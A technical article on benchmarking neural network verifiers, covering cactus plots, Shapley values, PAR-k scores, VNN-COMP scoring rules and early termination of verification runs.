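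The times also suggest that Bright's lead depends on the network. The instances come in three blocks of 50, presumably one for each of the benchmark's three networks. Bright typically needed 1.9 seconds per proof in the first block, 5.1 in the second and 10.8 in the third. NeuralSAT's typical time barely changed, from 10.5 to 11.2 seconds. If the later blocks use larger networks, NeuralSAT could well be faster than Bright on an even larger network.

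A cactus plot would show most of this. Bright's curve would have several distinct steps, NeuralSAT's proofs would form a single step, and SuperSimple's curve would jump from about one second to more than 18. But the plot wouldn't show which instances make up each step, because sorting the times discards that information.

### The same count from different instances

Vibecheck and ACT also tied on this benchmark, with 148 solved instances each. Vibecheck missed two counterexamples, both of which ACT found in 0.4 seconds. ACT missed a counterexample that Vibecheck found in 1.6 seconds and a proof that took Vibecheck 43 seconds. Running both tools would therefore solve all 150 instances. Running Bright, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple together would solve only 149, because all three failed on the same instance.

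Solved counts and cactus plots don't show which instances each tool solves quickly. Suppose one tool solves a first instance in 2 seconds and a second in 50, while another takes 50 seconds for the first and 2 for the second. Their cactus curves are identical, but running both tools in parallel would solve each instance in 2 seconds.

A scatter plot keeps two tools' times on each instance paired. Each instance is one point, with one tool's time on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are instances on which the tools are equally fast, and points at the far edge of one axis are instances that only the other tool solved. But each plot compares only two tools, so comparing every pair of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 would take 78 plots.

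### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

Two numbers summarise how much a tool adds to a group. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves within the limit. The marginal contribution of tool v is

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of instances that only v solves. The Shapley value comes from game theory. To compute it, imagine adding the tools to an empty set one at a time and counting how many newly solved instances v brings when it joins. The Shapley value is the average of that number over all possible joining orders.

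Here is an invented example with four instances:

| Instance | Tool F | Tool G | Tool H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | – |
| 2 | solved | solved | – |
| 3 | solved | solved | solved |
| 4 | – | – | solved |
| **Solved count** | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Marginal contribution** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value** | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The tools can join in six orders. Tool H comes first in two of them and adds two instances each time. In the other four it adds only instance 4. Its Shapley value is therefore (2 × 2 + 4 × 1)/6 = 4/3. A quicker way to get the same result is to divide the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solved it. By this method, Tool F gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3.

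F and G each have a marginal contribution of zero because they solve the same instances. Removing either one loses no instances, but removing both loses two of the four. The Shapley value gives both tools credit for those two instances, but unlike the marginal contribution, it does not show how many instances only one tool can solve.

### Results from 79 networks

König and colleagues applied both measures to eight complete verifiers, five running on CPUs and three on GPUs. They collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers from earlier research and tested 100 images on each, with a limit of 3,600 seconds per query. They used default settings and ran each tool only on the network types it was meant to support. The main analysis used a perturbation radius of 0.012, or about 3/255, and a broader analysis added eight other radii. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU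 time.

The results for the 2,500 instances from MNIST networks with ReLUs show how differently the same tools can rank depending on the measure. König and colleagues calculated these results separately for CPU-based and GPU-based tools.

| Tool | Hardware | Solved count | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Processor | 1,799 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | Processor | 1,754 | 18 | 600 |
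| Marabou | Processor | 1,001 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | Processor | 871 | 26 | 265 |
| BaBSB | Processor | 358 | 23 | 118 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most instances of all, yet its marginal contribution is zero, because either MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every instance that it did. Among the processor-based tools, the order by marginal contribution is almost the reverse of the order by solved count. BaBSB solved only a fifth as many instances as VeriNet but had more that no other processor-based tool could solve.

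There are few such instances, though. The five marginal contributions add up to 103, out of 1,913 instances that at least one of these tools solved. König and colleagues mostly report each tool's share of that sum, which is 0.25 for Neurify, and they describe its unique instances as a sizeable fraction. Neurify has 26 unique instances, about 1% of the 2,500. Readers can find the absolute numbers in the paper's appendix.

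The CIFAR-10 networks provide better evidence that the tools complement each other. BaDNB, the weakest GPU-based tool on MNIST, solved the most CIFAR-10 instances, with 2,332 of 2,500 against 1,828 for α,β-CROWN. These included 250 that no other GPU-based tool solved. Neurify solved 119 instances that no other processor-based tool did.

Not all of this reflects better search methods. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB often stopped with errors, most of them undefined. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it could not read images stored as three-dimensional arrays. A developer might fix such failures in a day, but a longer time limit would not help. Undetected wrong answers, such as a false "unsat" that only one tool returns, also improve a tool's score on both measures. Such errors are plausible because even leading verifiers sometimes disagree on an instance, as König notes.

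Marginal contributions also depend on which tools take part. When König and colleagues analysed all eight tools together, BaBSB's share fell from 0.22 to zero on the MNIST networks. For this analysis they divided the GPU-based tools' time limit by 46.9, to about 77 seconds, because renting a GPU costs that much more. The shorter limit hardly changed the solved counts on MNIST, where α,β-CROWN lost two instances and MN-BaB lost 20. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB lost 115, or about 5%.

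In the paper's cumulative plots for MNIST, MN-BaB leads α,β-CROWN at short time limits but falls behind at long ones. The counts above show that α,β-CROWN already led by 2,245 to 2,083 at 77 seconds, so the curves must cross earlier. α,β-CROWN would therefore have come first even if the limit had been 77 seconds instead of an hour.

The choice of instances can also change which tools look useful. Over all nine radii, Marabou had the highest marginal contribution of the CPU-based tools on MNIST, with 784 instances, and its share rose steeply as the radius grew. At a radius of 0.012 alone, it ranked third.

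König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition and found much less complementarity among the GPU-based tools there. α,β-CROWN dominated every category, and the marginal contributions of the other two tools were zero. They attribute this to the competition having only 17 networks for this kind of test. The teams' preparation probably contributed too, since they had presumably fixed many of the errors that an ordinary user would encounter.

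### What pooling does to a curve

Combining benchmarks in one plot can hide a tool's strength on one of them. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 counts of the three GPU-based tools add up to 4,075 for α,β-CROWN, 3,742 for MN-BaB and 3,520 for BaDNB. BaDNB comes last in these totals, although it was clearly the best of the three on CIFAR-10.

In VNN-COMP 2026, safeNLP and its 20-second limit have a large effect on the pooled plot. The benchmark supplied 32% of the regular track's instances, but 34% of the instances α,β-CROWN solved, 53% of SuperSimple's and 61% of nnenum's. SuperSimple must therefore have solved more than half of the instances on its pooled curve within about 20 seconds each, however slow it is on other benchmarks. A reader could easily mistake it for a fast tool that can't solve harder instances.

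One large benchmark can decide a ranking. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances in the regular track and NeuralSAT solved 2,637, but without the safeNLP benchmark, NeuralSAT would lead by 1,674 to 1,632.

The official score avoids this by weighting benchmarks equally, but safeNLP still decided third place in 2026. PyRAT beat NeuralSAT 1,813.6 to 1,725.5, and 96.9 of PyRAT's points came from safeNLP, where NeuralSAT scored zero because of 86 incorrect results. Without that benchmark, NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead.

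Weighting benchmarks equally also has a drawback, because one instance of the tiny cersyve benchmark then counts 90 times as much as one of safeNLP's. Neither weighting is likely to match what a particular user needs to verify, so separate plots for each benchmark are usually more useful than a pooled one.

### How to read a cactus plot

MetaRoom is a good benchmark to practise on. Its 100 instances test image classifiers for indoor robots against small camera movements. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright tied, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples each.

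1. **Find the time limit.** Compare it with the time you would allow, and check whether the times include startup. MetaRoom's limit averages about 210 seconds, which is far longer than most of its instances need.

2. **Look for crossings.** A crossing can also be hidden where one curve ends and another continues. In MetaRoom's case, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck reach 99 instances within six seconds. At a limit of ten seconds Bright has only 42, and it doesn't catch up until 31 seconds, when 52 of its proofs arrive almost together. Anyone with a ten-second limit should ignore the tie.

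3. **Check the slope at the right-hand end.** On a cactus plot, a curve that climbs steeply at the end belongs to a tool that needs much more time for each further instance. If the curve is still shallow close to the time limit, the tool was probably still solving instances when time ran out, and a longer limit would help. (On a cumulative plot it is the other way round.) None of the three tied tools solved anything on MetaRoom after 31 seconds, so raising the limit would probably change nothing.

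4. **Check the split between sat and unsat.** With only six known counterexamples, MetaRoom gives little information about how well a tool finds them. The CIFAR-10 results of König and colleagues have the opposite problem. Of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, 2,262 were sat, so BaDNB's lead there mostly reflects success at finding counterexamples.

5. **Get the running times for each instance.** PyRAT and NeuralSAT both solved 98 MetaRoom instances. The individual times show that NeuralSAT found a counterexample in 3.5 seconds that PyRAT missed, and that PyRAT needed 2.9 seconds for a proof that NeuralSAT missed. If a paper doesn't publish such data, it is worth asking the authors for it, because no one can reconstruct the pairing from a cactus plot.

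### The case for the plain table

A table gives exact counts in little space. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 instances and Vibecheck solved 158, a difference that is obvious in a table but hard to see on a plot with room for 200 instances.

Tables can also report incorrect results. On safeNLP, nnenum solved 841 instances and SuperSimple solved 823, but nnenum's 54 incorrect results reduced its benchmark score to 2.9, compared with 76.2 for SuperSimple.

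The solved count in a table is also enough for some users. If an engineer plans to check malware classifiers overnight, with 100 seconds for each property on similar machines, the tie between Bright, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple describes the choice fairly, because differences of a few seconds per proof would not matter.

A few extra columns would make a results table much more useful. Solved counts at 5 and 15 seconds are enough to separate the three tied tools on the malware benchmark, and take up far less space than a plot. A column counting the instances that only one tool solved would add some of the information that cactus plots lack.

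## Reducing the curves to one number

To rank its tools, a competition has to reduce each curve to a single number. Any such number fixes how much running time one more answer is worth. The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition, which compares programs that test whether a logical formula can be satisfied, imagined a solver that solves one more instance than its rival but is otherwise clearly worse. They thought the choice between the two probably had no single right answer and depended on the user.

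### Ten instances and two tools

Suppose tools P and Q run on ten instances with a limit of 100 seconds, and every run that doesn't produce an answer times out.

| Instance | Tool P | Tool Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 20 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 25 s |
| 4 | 2 s | 30 s |
| 5 | 3 s | 35 s |
| 6 | 4 s | 40 s |
| 7 | 7 s | – |
| 8 | – | 45 s |
| 9 | – | 50 s |
| 10 | – | – |

The usual summaries disagree about which tool is better:

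| Summary at 100 s | Tool P | Tool Q | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved count | 7 | 8 | Q |
| Mean time over solved instances | 2.9 s | 33.1 s | P |
| Mean time over instances both solved | 2.2 s | 28.3 s | P |
| PAR-1 | 32.0 s | 46.5 s | P |
| PAR-2 | 62.0 s | 66.5 s | P |
| PAR-10 | 302.0 s | 226.5 s | Q |

### Mean times

The mean time over solved instances is the total time a tool took on the instances it solved, divided by the number of those instances. A tool can lower this mean by timing out on a slow instance instead of solving it. If P had timed out on instance 7, the slowest one it solved, its mean would have fallen from 2.9 to 2.2 seconds.

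Mean solving time can favor a verifier that solves fewer instances. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple's mean over its 92 solved instances is below 8 seconds, while NNV's mean over its 177 is more than 14 seconds. SuperSimple therefore looks nearly twice as fast, though it solved only about half as many instances. A longer time limit also raises the mean, because it adds slow answers that a shorter limit would have cut off.

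Averaging only over the instances that all tools solved removes the reward for failing. It also removes the hard instances, which account for most of the difference between the tools. In the example, it drops instances 7, 8 and 9, the only ones that one of P and Q can solve and the other can't. A single weak tool can shrink the common set for the whole comparison. With SuperSimple included, the common set on the CIFAR-100 benchmark has at most 33 instances, all of them counterexamples, so the mean doesn't measure performance on proofs. This kind of average is reasonable for little besides comparing two versions of one tool that solve nearly the same instances.

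### Penalised averages

PAR-k, the penalised average running time, keeps every instance and charges k times the limit for each unsolved one. With n instances and a limit L,

PAR-k = (sum of times on solved instances + k · L · (n − N(L))) / n.

SAT competitions have used PAR-2, and PAR-10 is common in research on choosing a solver for each instance. The averages König and colleagues published are PAR-1 scores.

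The limit determines both which runs count as unsolved and the penalty for each. If the ten runs are repeated with a limit of 200 seconds and neither tool solves anything new, P's PAR-2 rises from 62.0 to 122.0 seconds and Q's from 66.5 to 106.5. Q now has the better score, although each tool's answers and solving times are unchanged.

To find where the verdict changes, suppose Q solves m more instances than P. Then Q has the better PAR-k exactly when

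(Q's total time on solved instances) − (P's total time on solved instances) < k · L · m.

One more answer therefore offsets k · L seconds of total running time. Q took 245 seconds more than P on its solved instances. Under PAR-2, Q's extra answer offsets 200 seconds when the limit is 100 seconds, so P ranks higher, and 400 seconds when the limit is 200 seconds, so Q ranks higher. The order changes at a limit of 122.5 seconds.

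If k is at least as large as the number of instances, PAR-k ranks tools by solved count and uses time only to break ties, because no amount of speed can make up for a missing answer. Many competitions apply that rule directly. The 2024 pseudo-Boolean competition ranked solvers by solved count and broke ties by total solution time. By 2026 the competition's results tables, published by the computer science laboratory CRIL, had a PAR-2 score as their leading column. CASC, the competition for automatic theorem provers, breaks ties by the mean time over solved problems, as *Competitive evaluation of automated reasoning tools* describes. Because tied tools have solved the same number of problems, a tool cannot gain an advantage in the tie-break by solving fewer, but it can by solving easier ones.

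A penalty can also outweigh the running times of solved instances even when k is far smaller than n. Unsolved runs already make up nearly all of α,β-CROWN's 96-second average on the MNIST networks of König and colleagues, and PAR-10 would raise that average to about 950 seconds. For a tool like this, which solves an instance in about a second or not at all, the PAR-k score is nearly proportional to the number of unsolved instances.

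PAR-k also counts an early "unknown" as a timeout. SuperSimple's PAR-2 on ACAS Xu is about 120 seconds, compared with less than 40 for NNV, even though SuperSimple finishes each instance within about ten seconds. Someone who runs SuperSimple first and passes the unsolved instances to a stronger tool loses only about ten seconds per failure, but PAR-2 counts each failure as 232 seconds.

When time limits differ, a plain average of PAR-2 scores weights failures very unequally. A failure on a Collins Aerospace instance with a one-hour limit adds 7,200 seconds to the total, as much as 180 failures on safeNLP. Dividing each time by the instance's own limit, as in a pooled plot, gives all failures equal weight.

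### The area under the curve and restricted mean time

Another way to get one number from a curve is to measure the area under N(t) from zero to the limit L. An instance solved at time Tᵢ adds one to the count from then on, so it contributes L − Tᵢ to the area, and an unsolved instance contributes nothing. With a limit of 100 seconds, the areas are 680 for P and 535 for Q.

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, the area under the survival curve S(t) up to the limit L is called the restricted mean time. It equals PAR-1, the average of min(Tᵢ, L), which is the time until a run either succeeds or reaches the limit. The area under N(t) up to L equals n · (L − PAR-1), so it gives the same ranking.

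PAR-1 has a clearer meaning than PAR-2 or PAR-10 because it contains no invented penalty. It can only underestimate the mean time the tool would need without a limit, and for a search that grows exponentially, the underestimate may be enormous. PAR-1 also depends on the limit. After 50 seconds, P has three instances unsolved and Q has two, so each further second of limit adds 0.3 seconds to P's restricted mean and 0.2 seconds to Q's. P leads by 14.5 seconds at a limit of 100 seconds, and if neither tool solves anything more, Q catches up at a limit of 245 seconds.

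All of this assumes a linear time axis. On a logarithmic axis, a solved instance contributes log(L/Tᵢ), which gives much more weight to very short times. Suppose one tool solves two instances in 0.1 and 90 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each. With a limit of 100 seconds, the linear areas are 109.9 and 180, so the second tool wins. With base-10 logarithms, the areas are 3.05 and 2.00, so the first tool wins.

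A logarithmic axis cannot start at zero, so the area also depends on the starting point chosen. If the axis starts at one second, the first tool's area falls to 2.05, and if it starts at two seconds, to 1.74, which is less than the second tool's 2.00. VNN-COMP corrects only roughly for startup, so a ranking should not depend on this choice. Anyone who reports an area should give both ends of the axis and its scale.

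### Runs with different limits

The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the unsolved share by (r − d)/r whenever a tool solves d of the r instances still running. If all instances have the same limit, the result is just the plain curve. Before the limit, a run leaves the group only by succeeding, so each numerator is the next denominator and everything in between cancels. For tool P,

S(7) = 8/10 · 6/8 · 5/6 · 4/5 · 3/4 = 3/10,

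which is the share that P leaves unsolved. The estimate therefore adds nothing for a benchmark like ACAS Xu, where every instance has 116 seconds.

When limits differ, the estimate assumes that runs stopped early would have kept succeeding at the same rate as those still going. This assumption fails if the limits depend on expected difficulty, as they do in the Relusplitter benchmark. Müller and colleagues report that a benchmark of MNIST classifiers in the 2022 competition allowed two minutes for the network with two layers and five minutes for those with four and six. All the evidence beyond two minutes therefore comes from the deeper networks.

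A small example shows the size of the error. Ten easy instances have a limit of 20 seconds and ten hard ones have a limit of 200. By 20 seconds a tool has solved eight easy and two hard instances, and it later solves three more hard ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share unsolved at 200 seconds is

10/20 · 7/8 · 6/7 · 5/6 = 0.31,

so about 69% solved. If the tool had needed only 30 seconds for each of the two unfinished easy instances, the true figure would be 75%. The estimate is too low because it treats those two like the stubborn hard instances that were still running. If a proposer gave the hardest instances the shortest limits, it would tend to be too high.

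Simple bounds are safer here. The tool solved 13 of the 20 instances, and two other runs stopped early but could have succeeded by 200 seconds, so the share solved by then is between 65% and 75%.

Treating "unknown" results as censored can overstate how many instances an incomplete verifier solves. Suppose a verifier solves five of ten instances in the first five seconds, returns "unknown" on four at six seconds and solves the last at seven. If the "unknown" runs are censored, only one run is left at seven seconds. The last factor in the Kaplan–Meier product is then 1 − 1/1 = 0, so the estimated fraction solved is 100%, although the tool solved six of ten. Runs that end in "unknown" have to stay in the at-risk group as unsolved until their time limit.

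### Comparing tools in pairs

None of these numbers shows whether a difference could be luck. Nikolić (2010), in *Statistical Methodology for Comparison of SAT Solvers*, ran four solvers 50 times on shuffled versions of each formula, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. One solver could solve anywhere from 111 to 161 problems in an industrial set, depending on which versions it received. In 10,000 simulated competitions between that solver and a close rival, with versions drawn at random, the rival won 8%.

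Nikolić instead estimates, for each formula, the probability that one solver is faster than the other, allowing for censored runs, and then averages over formulas. For the same pair, the average was 55.5%. The difference was statistically significant but small, which a ranking by solved count would not show. The method's main drawback is that it needs many runs per instance.

Allen Van Gelder's "careful ranking" (2011) compares two solvers instance by instance. The faster solver wins the instance, but small timing differences can count as ties. A third solver cannot affect the order of the two. For tools P and Q, P wins seven instances, Q wins two, and instance 10 is a tie. If each tool were equally likely to win any of the nine untied instances, a result at least this lopsided would occur 18% of the time, so P's lead is weak evidence that it is faster.

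Pairwise results are less sensitive to the limit than solved counts. Lowering the limit below the winner's time turns a win into a tie, but never into a loss. Van Gelder rescored the 2009 SAT Competition at a range of simulated limits and found that the top places changed far less often under careful ranking than under the existing rules.

The method has two drawbacks. A win by a few seconds counts as much as solving an instance the other tool can't solve, which is why P beats Q despite solving fewer instances. Pairwise results can also form a cycle, with one tool beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. Van Gelder found one such cycle among the low-ranked solvers of 2009, but none among the leaders.

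### VNN-COMP's time bonus

In 2021 and 2022, VNN-COMP scores included a speed bonus of up to two points per instance. In 2021, as Brix and colleagues describe, the organisers also cut the reward from ten points to one for counterexamples that a simple attack could find, so the maximum speed bonus on those instances was twice the reward for a correct answer.

An answer usually earned ten points, but a tool that was always fastest earned 12 per instance, so it could outrank a slower tool that solved almost 20% more instances. Smaller reversals happened in 2022. On an unscored CIFAR-10 benchmark, VeriNet came first with 1,486 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,479, although it solved 126 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 129. On another benchmark, MN-BaB solved 38 instances and tied with α,β-CROWN, which solved 39.

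The published results make it possible to recompute the 2022 scores without the bonus. The first four places stay the same, but fifth and sixth swap:

| Tool | Official score | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 408.4 | about 401 |
| PeregriNN | 399.0 | about 442 |

CGDTest is a testing tool that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, but it returned "unsat" on hundreds of instances, presumably whenever it found none. The organisers counted 41 incorrect results. An incorrect "unsat" that no other tool could expose earned ten points and often a bonus for speed. CGDTest finished fifth, one place ahead of PeregriNN, a complete verifier with no incorrect results.

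The organisers dropped the time bonus in 2023, but the reports for 2024 and 2025 read as if the change were new. Kaulen and colleagues write of the 2025 competition, "As opposed to previous years, no time bonus was awarded". Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) have the same sentence in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It comes from the 2023 report, where it was true. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed it to say that there was no bonus, as in the previous year.

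The rules in these reports give no reason for the change. My guess is that the most likely reason is that startup overhead was hard to measure, a problem that had already left third place undecided in 2021.

### Separate rankings at a short limit

SMT-COMP, the competition for solvers of logical formulas that involve numbers, bit vectors and similar objects, leaves speed out of its main score and publishes a second ranking for performance within 24 seconds. The two rankings can have different winners. In the bit-vector division of the 2025 parallel track, STP-Parti-Bitwuzla came first at the full time limit and Bitwuzla came first at 24 seconds (SMT-COMP, 2025). The 24-second ranking dates back to at least 2021, when Par4n led one division of an experimental cloud track overall and cvc5-gg led it at 24 seconds. Under the 2026 rules, the number of problems solved still determines the winners,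 and the organisers also recognise solvers on other criteria.

A similar ranking for VNN-COMP would look quite different from the official one, judging by the ten-second recount of ACAS Xu.

### Should a ranking reward speed?

Ladner and colleagues state that VNN-COMP compares verifiers on scalability and speed, but its score no longer depends on how quickly a verifier finishes within the time limit. On LinearizeNN, a proof that takes half a second scores no higher than one that takes 18 seconds. That difference would matter to anyone who verifies thousands of properties or repeats a check during training. Developers also have little reason to make a verifier faster if doing so doesn't raise its score.

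One objection to the speed bonus is that fractions of a second in the startup correction can decide which tool gets it. Another is that being 0.3 seconds faster than the next tool earned as much as being five minutes faster. And for a single safety case, a proof that takes an hour is far more useful than a quick "unknown".

Another objection to VNN-COMP's bonus is that it depended on which other tools took part. Beyer (2023), who chairs SV-COMP, wants a ranking measure to be easy to understand, reproducible and computable for one tool in isolation, and the bonus did not meet the last criterion. Suppose tools X and Y solve the same ten instances, with X faster on six and Y on four. With two points for the fastest tool and one for the second fastest, X earns 16 bonus points and Y earns 14. Now add tool Z, which is faster than X on all ten but slower than Y on Y's four. X drops to six points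 and Y to eight, so Y overtakes X although neither has changed.

SV-COMP uses CPU time only to break ties, which would be enough to separate Bright, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple on the malware benchmark. A second ranking at a short time limit would reward speed beyond breaking ties, and it passes Beyer's test because each tool's count depends only on its own runs. It needs no extra machine time if the organisers recount existing runs, but tools prepared for the long limit may then look slower than they could be. For VNN-COMP, a second ranking seems a better way to reward speed than bringing back the bonus, provided the organisers announce the short limit before teams submit their tools.

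## What unsolved runs cost and how to spend the time better

A run that times out adds nothing to a tool's solved count, yet it uses more machine time than any other run. On a hard benchmark, such runs can use nearly all of the machine time.

### 832 hours without an answer

When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, 2,994 runs reached the 1,000-second limit, taking about 832 hours in total. At the $3 an hour that VNN-COMP paid for most of its machines in 2022, that time would cost roughly $2,500. The hours were spread very unevenly across the six networks. According to the timeouts that Ladner and colleagues list, the wider CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255 accounts for 398 hours, and the two networks at 8/255 account for only 74 hours combined.

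If U(L) runs are unsolved at the time limit L and all of them ran until then, they take L · U(L) seconds in total. U(L) usually falls slowly once the easy instances are solved, so this total grows almost in proportion to the limit.

With a limit of 100 seconds, the same 2,994 runs would have taken 83 hours, about 748 fewer, but every answer that arrived between 100 and 1,000 seconds would have been lost. The published description doesn't give the number of those answers, m, but it must be at least 18, because Kaulen sampled 18 instances from that group for the benchmark. Each of the m answers therefore required at least 748/m hours of fruitless running on other instances. That is 7.5 hours per answer if m is 100, which would be hard to justify for a routine check, but only about 22 minutes if m is 2,000, which might be acceptable.

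Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on 500 instances of a CIFAR-10 benchmark called Marabou, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. The verifier solved 193 instances, and all 500 runs together took 51.7 GPU-hours. The 307 unsolved runs account for about 51.2 of those hours, so the 193 solved runs took little more than half an hour in total.

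With a ten-second limit, the runs would have taken at most 1.4 hours. They would have missed between 11 and 15 answers, the range Kaulen and colleagues give for instances solved after the first ten seconds. Allowing the remaining 590 seconds therefore took more than three GPU-hours per extra answer.

### Predicting which runs will time out

A shorter limit stops every run at the same point, including those about to finish. The method of Kaulen and colleagues instead stops a run once it looks very unlikely to finish in time. It works as follows:

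1. Run the verifier for ten seconds, then read a set of measurements from the search.
2. Give them to a model that estimates the probability that the run will reach the 600-second limit without an answer.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold θ, stop and return "unknown". Otherwise continue for ten seconds and repeat.

Some measurements are fixed when the search starts, such as the gap between the network's two highest scores on the original image, the bounds from the incomplete methods, how close the failed attack came to a counterexample, and the number of ReLUs whose input sign is still unknown. Others change during the search, such as the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the current lower bound, the search depth, and the time taken by the last GPU batch.

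The model is a random forest that combines the predictions of 200 decision trees. Each checkpoint has its own forest, because 10,000 subproblems may be a bad sign after ten seconds but a good one after 500. Suppose that after a minute, one run has raised its lower bound only from −2.0 to −1.9 and its subproblems keep multiplying, while another has raised its bound from −0.5 to −0.05. The model might give the first run a 99.5% chance of timing out and the second a 60% chance. With θ = 0.99, only the first run would stop.

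For α,β-CROWN, the number of subproblems and the current lower bound were among the most useful measurements. The initial bounds mattered mainly at early checkpoints. The number of open ReLUs, which limits how deep the search can go, mattered little, probably because 600 seconds was too short to explore the whole tree.

### Time saved and answers lost

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, a branch-and-bound verifier that also runs on GPUs. The 11 benchmarks covered image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but two of the tools did not support all the networks. With θ = 0.99, the totals over all benchmarks are:

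| Verifier | Benchmarks | Full runs | With early termination | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11 | 326 h | 71 h | 17 of 5,785 |
| VeriNet | 10 | 434 h | 132 h | 18 of 4,558 |
| Oval | 6 | 313 h | 39 h | 6 of 3,005 |

The paper's main figure, a 64% saving, is the average of the percentages for the 27 combinations of tool and benchmark. The saving in total hours is 77%, because the benchmarks with the most timeouts also tend to have the largest percentage savings.

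On the Marabou benchmark, early termination cut α,β-CROWN's time from 51.7 hours to 2.5 and lost one answer. The ten-second limit would have taken even less time, but it would have lost at least ten more answers. Early termination did worst where there was little time to save. On a small MNIST network, α,β-CROWN had failed on only one of 980 instances, and early termination lost ten correct answers while saving about a quarter of an hour. VeriNet lost eight of its 176 answers on Marabou, where the model had few late successes to learn from.

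The threshold sets the exchange rate between time and answers. For α,β-CROWN, the totals over the 11 benchmarks are:

| Threshold θ | Running time | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 h | 160 |
| 0.9 | 49 h | 41 |
| 0.99 | 71 h | 17 |
| No early termination | 326 h | 0 |

Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about 22 more hours and recovers 24 answers, at just under an hour each. Recovering the last 17 takes another 254 hours, or about 15 hours each. Unless every answer matters, as it might for a single safety case, a threshold of 0.99 seems a much better use of time than running everything to the time limit.

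These savings leave out the time needed to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues recorded full runs and simulated early termination on them, training on four fifths of the instances and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Anyone without such recordings would first have to run the training instances to the limit. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's full runs took 24.7 hours. Running four fifths of the instances in full and using early termination on the rest would take about 20.8 hours, a saving of 16% instead of the reported 80%. The method is worthwhile when a much larger set of similar instances follows, such as the 10,000 test images for each of Kaulen's six networks, and a smaller training sample gives good enough predictions.

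### Early termination in a fair comparison

Early termination can only remove points from a cactus plot. The plot omits unsolved runs, so it doesn't show the time saved, but each lost answer makes the curve slightly shorter. PAR-2 doesn't reflect the saved time either, because it counts an early stop as a timeout. A tool that uses a quarter of the machine time can therefore look slightly worse on both measures. The saving is visible only if the comparison also reports the total time each tool used.

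Stopping runs early also affects some tools more than others. On the Oval21 benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 210 instances and Oval solved 201 in full runs. With θ = 0.5, the counts fell to 195 and 169, so the gap grew from 9 instances to 26. Part of that gap comes from the predictors rather than the verifiers. To rank tools, organisers should let every run go to the time limit, or at least rerun a random sample of the stopped runs in full to estimate how many solved instances each tool lost.

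In a Kaplan–Meier estimate, the stopped runs should count as unsolved up to the original limit, like any other early "unknown". They provide no evidence about longer limits.

### Running the fast tool first

When two tools' curves cross, an obvious idea is to run the fast starter for a few seconds and then hand the unsolved instances to the complete verifier. Suppose tool A runs for a seconds and tool B gets the rest of the limit, L − a. The number of solved instances is

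N_A(a) + N_B(L − a) − N_AB(a, L − a),

where N_AB(a, L − a) counts the instances that both tools solve within their own shares of the time. This schedule beats running B alone only if A contributes more new answers in its a seconds than B would have gained in its last a seconds.

On ACAS Xu, a schedule that gives SuperSimple and NNV ten seconds each solves fewer instances than running NNV alone for 20 seconds, even though the two tools' curves cross at 18 seconds. In ten seconds, SuperSimple solves 92 instances and NNV solves 47, and all of NNV's are counterexamples. NNV found every known counterexample in the benchmark, so its 47 include the 38 that SuperSimple found. The schedule therefore solves 92 + 47 − 38 = 101 instances, which is more than SuperSimple solves alone, but NNV alone solves at least 115 in the same 20 seconds.

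The same calculation at other limits, always with ten seconds for SuperSimple, gives:

| Total limit | SuperSimple alone | NNV alone | SuperSimple, then NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 s | 92 | 47 | 98–101 |
| 20 s | 92 | at least 115 | 101 |
| 28 s | 92 | at least 154 | 108–140 |
| 116 s | 92 | 177 | 177–184 |

The schedule is clearly the best choice only in a narrow window just before the crossover. At 28 seconds it is certainly worse than NNV alone. It can produce at most 140 results there, 93 proofs and 47 counterexamples, because neither tool proves any of the first 46 properties in its share of the time.

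At the full time limit, the schedule loses no answers, because it still gives NNV 106 seconds and NNV's last answer arrived after 98.3 seconds. The schedule might gain up to seven answers, because NNV missed nine proofs and SuperSimple also failed on at least two of these, according to the times that Ladner and colleagues published.

The gain is small because the two tools are good at the same easy instances. A modern complete verifier also runs an attack and bound propagation before its search, so running SuperSimple first partly repeats that work. A first tool with a different strength is more useful. On Challenging Certified Training, Vibecheck found all its counterexamples within 8.4 seconds, including one that α,β-CROWN missed. Running Vibecheck for nine seconds before α,β-CROWN would solve one more instance, unless α,β-CROWN needed the last nine seconds of its time limit to solve another.

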